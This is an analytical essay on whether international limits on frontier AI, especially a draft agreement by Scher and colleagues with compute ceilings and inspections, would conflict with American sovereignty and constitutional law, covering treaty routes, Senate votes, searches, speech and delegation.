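In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would coordinate inspections but rely heavily on the two leading governments, the United States and China. Each would run its own verification effort, using its intelligence services, and would receive everything the technical body learned. Checks at monitored sites would be continuous and might include resident inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic.

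Members could also ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. The Council would have to approve it by consensus, after which the country concerned would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Each country would have to accept at most 20 of these a year, and could reject individual inspectors. The consensus rule would let the United States and China each block challenge inspections on their own soil, which would protect their sovereignty but make cheating harder to catch.

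Yoo complained that Congress cannot control the Chemical Weapons Convention's international inspectorate. The draft only partly answers this complaint. American inspectors would answer to the US government, but the Chinese inspectors in American data centres would answer to the Chinese government, and the technical body's staff would answer to a Director-General whom both governments appoint.

A national agency in each member country would handle ordinary enforcement, penalising companies and researchers who broke the rules. Above these agencies, the Council could require extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. The proposal also suggests chips that the Council could switch off remotely. The consensus rule seems to let the United States block any of these measures against itself.

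The draft's exception is Protective Actions. A member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement could act alone as a last resort, possibly by sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. The target could be in another member country. Other members would promise not to retaliate against a measured action, and the Council would review it afterwards. But if the country that acted sat on the Council, it could presumably block a finding against itself.

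Scher and colleagues point out that states already claim a right of self-defence, and argue that spelling out the conditions should reduce abuse. A sovereigntist should still find this part of the draft the hardest to accept, because by joining, the United States would promise not to retaliate for some attacks on its territory, and the attacker would be the first to judge whether the conditions were met.

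### Calls, a bill, a convention and two recent arrangements

Far more governments have backed a much weaker text. On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" with the support of 22 political leaders, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, but not those of Britain, France, the United States or China.

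The statement stayed open for more signatures. *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (PYMNTS, 2026) summarises a later commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr mention more than 30 political leaders who had endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency. That call is probably the same statement.

The signatories asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*), so "endorsed an agency" may be too strong. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds. The signatories also asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents (CNA, *Singapore backs international call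 for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

None of this obliges a government or a company to do anything. The leaders did not say where the thresholds would be or whether members would have to adopt the standards. That last point will matter most if governments ever negotiate a text, because binding standards would take many decisions away from members' voters, while an institution that only calls meetings would take none.

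LaForge and Orr also suggest that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil could jointly close their markets to companies that do not meet safety requirements. This would affect American companies whether or not the United States had signed anything. But each country would be deciding what may be sold on its own territory, which is an ordinary use of sovereignty.

#### A ban by act of Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is as drastic as the institute's draft, but it is a domestic law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. According to the sponsors' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*,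 people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

According to the sponsors, the short international part would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. This sets a goal for American officials, but it does not create an international body or commit the country to a particular agreement. The United States would still have to consent to any agreement that followed.

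The innovation argument counts against this bill, but the democratic one does not, because Congress would pass the ban and could repeal it.

#### A binding convention without an AI regulator

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but would also have to ratify the convention to become a party.

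The convention binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also address the risks from other private companies' use of AI, but have more choice about how. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

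The convention contains no compute limit and no list of banned systems. The closest it comes is requiring each state to consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, which the state decides for itself. A conference of the parties can discuss how the convention is working and make recommendations, but it cannot order a country to change its law. The convention leaves oversight to national bodies.

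A sovereigntist could still object to the convention's content, because it covers how a state treats its own people and its principles are broad. Spiro found both complaints about international law among the new sovereigntists. But the claim that outsiders will make later rules for Americans does not apply to the convention.

#### Washington, Beijing and the companies

The Straits Times reported that senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September 2026 and promised further talks on AI safety. After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping that week, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Beijing calls the talks the "China-U.S.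 AI Dialogue".

As announced, these are arrangements for talking. They set no limit and give nobody the power to inspect a data centre or stop a training run, so each government remains free to do as it likes.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not an agreement between governments. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court could enforce it, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

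The president and six companies settled these terms without Congress. That is grounds for a democratic complaint about American government, but the complaint does not involve any foreigner.

### What the objection can reach

| Text | Is it binding? | Whom does it bind? | What does it forbid? | Who decides? | Who inspects? | Who enforces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Yes, if adopted | Member states, and companies through national law | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training from 10^22, large unmonitored chip clusters, some research | The US and China, with a technical body under their veto | US and Chinese inspectors and the technical body | National agencies, the Council and, as a last resort, single states |
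| Leaders' call of September 2026 | No | Nobody | Nothing | Each government | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Yes, if enacted, as US law | People and companies subject to US law | Superintelligence and, for a time, advanced AI development | Congress and a federal agency | The federal agency | The US government |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify | Those states | Uses of AI that violate its principles, with no compute limit | Each state, with recommendations from a conference | National oversight bodies | Each state |
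| US-China dialogue and incident channel | No, as announced | Nobody | Nothing | Each government | Nobody | Nobody |
| White House Accord | No | Nobody in law; six companies made promises | Nothing in law | The companies, with an overseer chosen by the president | External auditors | Nobody in law |

Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would give people outside the United States the power to decide what Americans may do with AI. The other proposals either bind no state or give no outside body the power to command one. Critics may have good reasons to dislike these proposals, but they can't correctly object that the proposals would transfer power to an unaccountable global body.

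It is useful to check whether a proposal's text lets someone outside the country give an order the country must obey, or withhold a permission it needs. If it doesn't, the objection does not yet apply. The usual error is to treat every form of cooperation as "global governance". Trump condemned a "globalist scheme" to control AI the day after the leaders published their call, which contained no binding rules, and later that week his own administration announced a dialogue with China. The label "global governance" does not distinguish the call from the dialogue.

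Advocates of strong limits can make the same mistake in reverse. They may point out, correctly, that international cooperation on AI is mostly harmless talk, and then ask for an agency that licenses training runs. But the fact that a channel for communicating about incidents is harmless is no evidence that such an agency would be.

A sovereigntist might reply that harmless steps lead to dangerous ones. The draft offers some support for this. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, continues with secure communication channels and information exchange, and ends with the full agreement. They call the path hypothetical, but the new incident channel would fit near its beginning. Even so, a government that has agreed to a telephone line would have to decide separately whether to accept a ban on training. The worry is a good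 reason to read the next text closely.

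## Checking consent and rights under the national constitution

Whether Americans have consented to an AI limit depends on American law, and a proposal's text may not settle the question. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, leaves out how a country would join. The United States has four ways of making an international commitment, and elected legislators vote in only two of them.

| Route | Who votes | Binding under international law? |
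|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | The Senate, by two thirds of those present | Yes |
| Executive agreement authorised by Congress | Both houses, by majority, before or after the negotiations | Yes |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | Nobody | Yes |
| Non-binding commitment | Nobody | No |

### The four routes

The president negotiates an Article II treaty before submitting it to the Senate, and may still decline to ratify it after the Senate consents.

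Congress can instead authorise an executive agreement by passing an ordinary law. If it votes after the negotiations, members can read the agreed text first. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, by 234 votes to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate. The Senate majority would have been too small for a treaty. In 1972 Congress used the same route to approve a five-year freeze on missile launchers that President Nixon had agreed with the Soviet Union. Congress could approve a compute ceiling the same way, which would answer Rubenfeld's complaint that treaties bypass the House.

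Congress can authorize the president in advance to make a certain kind of agreement, and the result can bind the country before any legislator has read it. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) reports that this is the most common kind of executive agreement and that the kind approved afterwards is the rarest. Some authorizations are more specific than others. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) contrasts the CLOUD Act, which sets detailed conditions for data-sharing agreements with other countries, with the Foreign Assistance Act, which lets the president give military aid on whatever terms he thinks will promote security and peace. An AI statute as broad as the Foreign Assistance Act would be weak evidence that Congress had agreed to any particular limit.

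Lee argues that Congress needs a treaty, not an ordinary law, to put the country under an outside body that makes decisions or settles disputes. If he is right, both houses could approve a fixed compute ceiling by majority, but an agency that licensed training runs would need the approval of two thirds of the Senate. American practice does not follow this rule. Congress approved membership of the World Trade Organization by ordinary legislation in 1994, although the organisation's panels rule on American trade measures. Lee himself cites the world trade agreement as an example of proper consent, though it was not approved as a treaty. It won 76 votes in the Senate, which would have been enough for one.

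The president can make some binding agreements alone. According to Hathaway and colleagues, these must rest on powers that the Constitution gives the president independently of Congress, such as commanding the armed forces, recognising foreign governments or settling claims against them. Limiting what private companies may do with their own chips does not look like an exercise of any of these powers.

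However, presidents have read their powers more broadly than that. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) examined the legal grounds that the State Department has published since 2023. The department cited only the president's authority over the "conduct of foreign relations" for the agreement that set up the Board of Peace, an international body. That phrase does not appear in Article II. A president could try to join an AI agency on the same basis.

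Congress has tried to close this route for weapons. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the government from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or further legislation. That rule might apply to an AI limit on military systems, but probably not to one on commercial developers alone. In either case, a president acting alone would have trouble enforcing the agreement, because an American company could argue that it had broken no domestic law.

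Non-binding commitments need no vote, and the executive branch maintains that it can make them on almost any subject (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway 2023, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*). The government has already made such commitments on AI, including a political understanding among several countries on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which the Congressional Research Service lists. The US-China incident channel, as announced, is also non-binding.

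### The Senate arithmetic

A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. If all 100 senators vote, 67 must approve it, so 34 can block it. If ten are absent, 60 can approve it and 31 can block it.

Each state has two senators, so the senators from 17 states are enough to block a treaty. In the 2020 census, the 17 smallest states, from Wyoming with about 577,000 people to Mississippi with 2.96 million, had 24.6 million people between them, out of 330.8 million in all 50 states.

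24.6 million ÷ 330.8 million = 7.4%

In principle, then, senators who represent about 7 per cent of the population could stop an AI treaty that all the others supported. Senators who represent about 32 per cent of the population could also approve a treaty, because the 34 smallest states have 104.8 million people and 68 senators, one more than a treaty needs.

Neither extreme is likely, since small states such as Vermont and Wyoming rarely vote together. The blocking minorities that matter in practice are partisan. According to a passage that Lee quotes, 34 Republican senators in the Congress of 2011 and 2012 signed a letter promising to vote against the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. That was enough to stop ratification without a vote.

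The requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty counts heavily against the claim that an AI treaty would be imposed on Americans without consent. Neither party has held 67 Senate seats since the 1960s, so a treaty needs votes from both. Very few domestic laws need that much support. The difficulty is instead that a clear majority of Americans could want a binding limit and fail to get one. The power to make agreements is also part of self-rule, and the treaty clause makes that power hard for a majority to use.

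### How presidents make most agreements now

Presidents have responded by using the treaty route less often. From the late 1930s to the end of the Obama administration, only about 6 per cent of US international agreements were Article II treaties, according to Hathaway and colleagues. Bill Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, George W. Bush about 12 and Barack Obama about five. Donald Trump sent five in total in the first three and a half years of his first term. When a House committee asked in 2015 why the nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

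Binding executive agreements have also become rarer. Bradley and colleagues report an average of 257 a year under Clinton and 148 under Obama, and count 62 in 2022. They argue that non-binding commitments have replaced many of these agreements and made up most of the consequential agreements of the three administrations before they wrote. Bradley and Goldsmith, two of the three authors, also wrote the 1997 article that Spiro called the new sovereigntists' opening salvo, so a general enthusiasm for international law does not explain their worry about presidents acting alone.

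Congress has responded mainly by demanding information. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the State Department to send Congress the executive agreements that the Senate never voted on. Since September 2023, the department has also had to report significant non-binding commitments, state the legal authority for each one, and publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, has checked compliance with these rules. Its report *International Commitments* (2026) covers the 311 agreements and non-binding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. The department reported 90 of them late. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials had concluded it. In the sample GAO examined, the department missed the publication deadline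 about half the time.

Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, reports in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) that 88 of the 311 were non-binding. He thinks compliance has worsened since March 2025, and cites a lawsuit in which the legal publication Lawfare accuses the second Trump administration of failing to publish or explain a range of agreements on deportation, defence and trade.

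The legal grounds for executive agreements can also be weak. Hathaway and colleagues obtained 5,689 of the memos that the State Department sent to Congress with these agreements between 1989 and 2017. Fewer than half cited a law or treaty that clearly authorised a binding agreement. Almost a fifth cited nothing that, in the researchers' view, supported one. For every non-binding instrument, the department now gives the same general sentence about the president's role in foreign affairs.

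The reporting law exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Nixon (2026) reports in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About* that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements when Bradley and colleagues sued for its records. The exemption matters especially for AI because an informal understanding about inspecting Chinese and American data centres would probably involve intelligence agencies, so Congress might never see it.

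Molly Nixon, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, also argues that telling Congress about a commitment is not the same as asking for its consent. Someone who objects to international AI limits because voters must control the rules should therefore worry more about an informal deal than about a treaty. A treaty would face public debate and a two-thirds vote, while two presidents could begin an informal deal with a phone call.

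An informal deal is not legally binding, and the next president can drop it at once. But Bradley and colleagues point out that non-binding commitments often work much like binding ones, because international law itself depends largely on reputation and on each side responding to what the other does. If the United States and China each held their largest training runs below an agreed size, the limit might affect American companies for years without a vote in Congress.

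### What one vote can authorise

A ratified AI treaty would answer the objection about domestic consent, as long as senators knew what they were accepting. Rubenfeld's point that consent at the start is not enough would still stand, and American practice gives it some support.

A treaty can become the legal basis for later agreements that nobody votes on. The Congressional Research Service found that the State Department had relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention and its implementing statute to make executive agreements with the Convention's international organisation about testing the skill of chemical laboratories. Those agreements are fairly harmless, but an AI treaty might similarly become the basis for agreements on who may enter data centres.

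The Supreme Court upheld an executive agreement on which country would try American soldiers accused of crimes in Japan, partly because the Senate had known when it approved the underlying security treaty that such an agreement was planned. The Congressional Research Service thinks it unclear whether the Court would have agreed if the Senate had not known. The Senate's prior knowledge is one useful test of consent. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues would pass this test, but the technical body's later decisions about which research to ban might not.

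The Senate can deal with part of this problem in advance by attaching conditions to its consent, such as requiring the president to return for a new vote before accepting any lower ceiling. Congress has also delayed some agreements until it had time to examine them, set expiry dates on the permission to make others, and withheld money. These tools work only on decisions that need American agreement or money. If other governments could change the rule by outvoting the United States, a Senate condition might forbid the president to accept the change, but the country would still have an obligation to the other members.

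### Why a treaty cannot override constitutional rights

A treaty does not override the Constitution, though the claim that it does is the usual error about rights. The error has a basis in the text, which makes federal statutes supreme law when Congress makes them in pursuance of the Constitution, but treaties supreme law when they are made under the authority of the United States. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes pointed out this difference in *Missouri v. Holland* in 1920.

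The case began after federal courts struck down a law protecting migratory birds because they thought the matter belonged to the states. The government then made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the new law. The treaty had allowed the federal government to do something that, according to the lower courts, Congress could not do without one.

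The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* explains that the treaty power has no list of permitted subjects. Some lawyers, though, think a treaty has to concern a matter of real international interest. The Holland decision alarmed enough people that senators tried in the 1950s to amend the Constitution to restrict treaties. The main version fell one vote short in the Senate in 1954.

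*Missouri v. Holland* decided how treaties affect the division of power between the federal government and the states, but not whether a treaty can take away individual rights. Holmes said that the treaty power might have limits. The ruling probably matters little for AI. Developers of frontier models get their chips, electricity and customers from many states, so Congress can regulate training under its ordinary power over commerce, even without a treaty.

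The Supreme Court considered the question of rights in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert had killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. An agreement with Britain allowed American military courts to try the families of servicemen, and a court-martial convicted her without a civilian jury. The Supreme Court first upheld this kind of trial, but a year later it reversed itself and ruled that a court-martial could not try a civilian family member for a capital crime in peacetime.

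Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country could give any branch of government power "free from the restraints of the Constitution". He argued that the Constitution's odd wording about treaties was meant to keep older ones in force, such as the peace treaty that ended the Revolutionary War. Only three other justices joined his opinion, and two more agreed with the result on narrower grounds. But the Court treated Black's rule as well established in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). It struck down a ban on hostile signs near embassies in Washington, even though the government partly defended the ban by citing its international duty to protect foreign diplomats.

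A treaty can let Congress regulate something it would otherwise have to leave to the states, but it cannot let Congress do what the Constitution forbids the federal government to do. So if the Constitution bars Congress from authorising a certain search of a data centre by statute, the president and Senate cannot authorise that search by treaty either.

### Whether an agency could give orders in American courts

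Even a treaty that respects every right might alarm a sovereigntist if it let an international body command Americans directly. *Medellín v. Texas* is the main case on whether a treaty can do that. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had never been told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

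The Supreme Court (2008) sided with Texas. It looked at the wording of the treaties to see whether the president who negotiated them and the senators who approved them had meant them to be self-executing, meaning that courts could enforce them without a further statute. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) lists the three treaties at issue: the UN Charter, the Statute of the International Court of Justice and a protocol on consular disputes. None was self-executing in the relevant respect. The Court also held that the president alone could not make them domestic law, though Congress could have. Texas executed Medellín a few months later.

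*Medellín* gives Americans considerable protection against an international AI agency. If the agency's council ordered a company in Texas to stop a training run, the order would have no force in an American court unless the treaty was self-executing on that point or Congress had passed a law to enforce such orders. The Senate can remove any doubt by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, that the treaty is not self-executing. Ku and Yoo want judges to presume that treaties are not self-executing, and *Medellín* moves partway towards that presumption.

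But this protection did not release the United States from the international judgment, which it breached when Texas carried out the execution. A country that joins an AI agency and then cannot enforce the agency's orders at home keeps control of its own courts, but it breaks its promise to comply. China might then stop complying too.

### A chemical weapons treaty in Pennsylvania

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for an AI limit, because it restricts private industry and opens its plants to international inspectors. The US Senate consented to it on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Eighteen months later, both houses of Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which made the treaty's prohibitions binding on private people.

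Federal prosecutors later used that statute against Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania. She had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox, door knob and car door handles of a woman who was pregnant by Bond's husband. The woman once suffered a minor burn, which she treated with water. Bond pleaded guilty to possessing a chemical weapon but kept her right to appeal, and argued that a treaty could not give Congress authority over a local assault.

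All nine justices agreed in 2014 that Bond's conviction could not stand, according to SCOTUSblog's *Bond v. United States*. According to ASIL's summary, the majority ruled that the statute did not cover a "purely local" crime, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to intrude so far into the work of the states. The majority did not decide the constitutional question. *Missouri v. Holland* therefore survived, although Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas wanted to narrow it.

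An AI statute could avoid Bond's problem by being specific. A court might well read a ban on "dangerous AI" narrowly, as the Supreme Court did with the chemical weapons statute. But if Congress wrote the draft agreement's threshold of 16 H100 chips into the law, judges would have little doubt that it meant to cover even clusters small enough to keep in a rented office or a garage.

### Foreign inspectors in American data centres

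The Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches covers business premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors could not enter an ordinary workplace without a warrant if the owner refused. For a routine inspection, a judge can issue an administrative warrant without evidence that the owner has broken the law, as long as the inspectors chose the site under a reasonable, neutral plan. A criminal search warrant is harder to get because it requires probable cause, meaning evidence that makes it reasonably likely the search will find signs of a crime.

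The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine inspections of declared plants and challenge inspections of suspicious sites. The US Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent to the treaty. One requires the US government, when an owner refuses entry, to obtain an administrative warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal warrant for a challenge inspection. Congress put the same rules into the implementing statute.

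The Convention allows for this by requiring a country to give inspectors the greatest degree of access while taking account of its constitutional obligations on property rights and searches. So if an American judge refuses a warrant, the United States is not automatically in breach, though it still has to find another way to address the suspicion. The draft by Scher and colleagues would be easier to defend in the Senate if it contained similar wording.

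Several other conditions would carry over to AI with little change:

- The Senate declared that the Convention does not require or authorise anything the Constitution prohibits.
- Amendments have to come back to the Senate for its consent, as new treaties do.
- Chemical samples taken in the United States may not go to foreign laboratories. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that inspectors may not take copies of a model or its code out of the country.
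- If an employee of the inspectorate leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, and the organisation will not lift the employee's immunity from prosecution, the president must withhold half of the American contribution.

Congress went further in the implementing statute and allowed the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, a right the Convention does not give its members. Many sovereigntists would welcome this provision, but every other member could pass one like it. If China did so under an AI agreement, it could keep inspectors out of the data centres that American officials most wanted to see.

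Courts would probably uphold routine visits to declared data centres as constitutional, but challenge inspections are more doubtful. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to 108 hours between the inspectors' arrival in the country and their entry to the site, whereas the draft AI agreement allows 24 hours after the Council has approved the inspection. An American official would have one day to persuade a judge that there was probable cause, perhaps with secret evidence from a Chinese intelligence service. No member of the Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, so it provides no experience to draw on.

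The draft's continuous monitoring goes beyond what the Convention normally requires of private plants, and a warrant suits a single search better than a permanent presence. Congress could make monitoring a condition of a licence to operate a large data centre. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants. The courts have also relaxed the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated trades, such as selling guns and liquor. But in 2015 the Supreme Court refused to include hotels among them, and data centres don't have a longer history of close regulation than hotels do. An unmonitored cluster in a home would be even harder to inspect, since the Fourth Amendment protects homes most strongly.

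The nationality of the inspectors raises a separate constitutional problem. In a 1998 article, Yoo argued that the Chemical Weapons Convention gave significant federal authority to international inspectors whom no American official had appointed. He relied on the Appointments Clause, which requires people with such authority to take office in ways the Constitution prescribes, usually by presidential appointment. The common reply is that those inspectors only observe and report, while American officials escort them and obtain the warrants. That reply is much weaker under the draft AI agreement, because a Chinese inspector could refuse permission for an American company's training run. A safer design would let foreign inspectors object and leave the decision to an American official.

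### Bans on publishing research

The First Amendment is the most serious constitutional obstacle to the draft. The draft's ceiling on computation mainly regulates how people use machines, but the draft would also ban research on better training methods, and a ban on publishing such research regulates speech.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a government scheme to classify AI research as secret would be a classic prior restraint, an order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional, and the government would have to prove that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Under *Reid*, the same test would apply if the ban came from a treaty rather than domestic law. Aaron Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the constitutional obstacle.

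That test fits a single dangerous secret better than it fits AI research, where progress comes from many separate improvements. A professor who published a method that saved 5 per cent of the computation could reasonably say that her paper posed no immediate threat. The government would mainly be worried about the combined effect of a hundred such papers, which the test does not easily cover.

The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which Mark and Scher think could serve as a model for AI. Under the Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person never worked for the government. The Act's strongest test in court came in 1979, when a federal judge relied on it to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after other publications printed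 similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Act was constitutional.

Software has some protection as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get an export licence before publishing an encryption program called Snuffle. A federal district court treated his code as speech and ruled for him, but the case never set a binding national precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers produced by training. They also think a law requiring approval before a model is released is more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publishing research, if the law includes clear standards and safeguards for developers.

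This suggests that a constitutional version of the agreement would concentrate on chips, training runs and released models and give up most of the restrictions on publication. Without those restrictions, a fixed ceiling would limit capability less each year. The negotiators would also have to settle which restrictions to keep before the Senate votes. Otherwise the United States might promise other countries a ban that its own courts would refuse to enforce.

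## Checking who can change the limits and who controls the body

A fixed limit on AI training weakens as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly saving in computation that Scher and colleagues cite, a developer needs only a tenth as much after

log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1 years,

so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 in about two years just to hold capability steady. Progress can also come in jumps. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

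Somebody therefore needs the power to change the ceiling, perhaps at short notice. The sovereignty objection is strongest here, because senators cannot vote on a ceiling that a council will choose three years later.

### How much power governments delegate

International delegation is a grant of power to an international body to make later decisions that bind or direct its member states. Scholars disagree about how much the term should cover. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, count any grant of authority by two or more states to an international body to make decisions or take actions. The law professor Edward Swaine counts only the authority to develop binding rules with some legal effect, while Ku counts only transfers of powers that the Constitution gives the federal government.

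How common delegation looks depends largely on how it is defined. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, found that almost half of international agreements delegate something, most often the settlement of disputes. Guzman and Landsidle (2008), in *The Myth of International Delegation*, re-examined her data on nearly a hundred agreements and found none that let an outside body add rules. In seven, the member states could jointly add rules, though perhaps only if all of them agreed. They also point out that, under Bradley and Kelley's definition, countries that attend the Olympics have delegated the award of medals.

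Andrew Guzman, a law professor at Berkeley, and Jennifer Landsidle, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, conclude that serious delegation of lawmaking to international bodies is a myth, with two large exceptions, the European Union and the UN Security Council. They quote Bolton as someone who exaggerates the extent of this delegation. But they concede that moving a decision to an international body takes it farther from citizens and reduces democratic control.

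They argue that governments keep control of the important decisions. Changing the founding articles of the International Monetary Fund, for instance, takes three fifths of the members with 85 per cent of the votes. The United States has about 16.5 per cent, so no change can pass without its support. Guzman and Landsidle also quote Hathaway's (2008) answer to the new sovereigntists, which is that an international body controls states only for as long as they agree to it. Whether this is true depends on how easily a country can leave.

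This is a good reply to Bolton's picture of global rule spreading into every field of policy, but it doesn't defend a new AI agency. Letting an agency lower the training ceiling by majority vote would count as delegation even under Swaine's definition, and the rarity of such delegation wouldn't make it more acceptable to the people it bound.

Bradley and Kelley offer a more useful test, measuring the extent of a delegation by the legal effect of the body's decisions and by the body's independence. A scientific panel may be very independent, but it binds nobody. The council in the draft by Scher and colleagues would make binding decisions, but it could make few of them without American agreement. A council that could outvote the United States would score high on both. Zaring, in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law*, quotes Ku on why this should worry Americans: power given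 to an international organisation is "largely independent of other mechanisms of federal control", unlike power given to a federal agency or a state.

### An American court on later decisions

The closest American case on whether such a body's decisions become domestic law concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers inject into soil before planting and that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-damaging chemicals, agreed that developed countries would stop making and using it by 2005. They also agreed to meet each year to permit exemptions for critical uses.

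For 2005 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons, of which 7,659 could be newly made and the rest had to come from existing stocks. One of their conditions was that a country should permit new production only if its stocks were too small. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) permitted all 7,659 tons, although the evidence suggested that American stocks were at least as large as the whole allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for breaking the conditions.

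The group lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), where the judges held that the members' decisions were not "law" that an American court could enforce. If they were law, Congress would either have delegated lawmaking to an international body or have let others amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's consent. The judges avoided that constitutional problem by reading the treaty as an "ongoing international political commitment". They imagined the United States signing a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and the three governments later agreeing at a meeting on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. They wrote that nobody would say this agreement had changed American law.

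Bradley had suggested in 2003 that courts could ease the constitutional worry by treating the decisions of international bodies as non-self-executing, and the ruling has roughly that effect. It protects an American company well against an AI agency, but with two gaps.

The ruling covers only American courts. In Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentator questioned whether such decisions by the Protocol's members are really only political commitments. The doubt is reasonable, because the Protocol bans methyl bromide except in the amounts its members decide to permit. Their decision therefore seems to settle how much a country may make under international law.

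The other gap is larger. Both sides in the case agreed that the exemption decisions were not "adjustments", the Protocol's term for changes to the phase-out timetables themselves. The 1997 deadline was an adjustment that no country had to ratify, and Congress had already defined the Protocol in American law to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties". So Congress can make an international body's later decisions part of domestic law if it words the statute to include them.

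A statute can also keep out later changes to a treaty's limits. When Congress wrote the methyl bromide deadline into law in 1998, it told the EPA to follow the Protocol's timetable as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to be no stricter. If the members later brought the deadline forward, the EPA could not use that provision to follow them. Whether an AI statute adopts a treaty's ceiling as later adjusted or as it stands on the date of enactment may matter more to self-rule than anything in the treaty.

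### How existing treaties change their rules

The Montreal Protocol goes furthest in letting a majority overrule the rest. Its members must first try to agree unanimously on any adjustment to the timetable for chemicals it already covers. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide for everyone, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The new timetable then binds even the countries that voted against it, and they have no right to opt out. In practice, the members have always reached agreement without a vote. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

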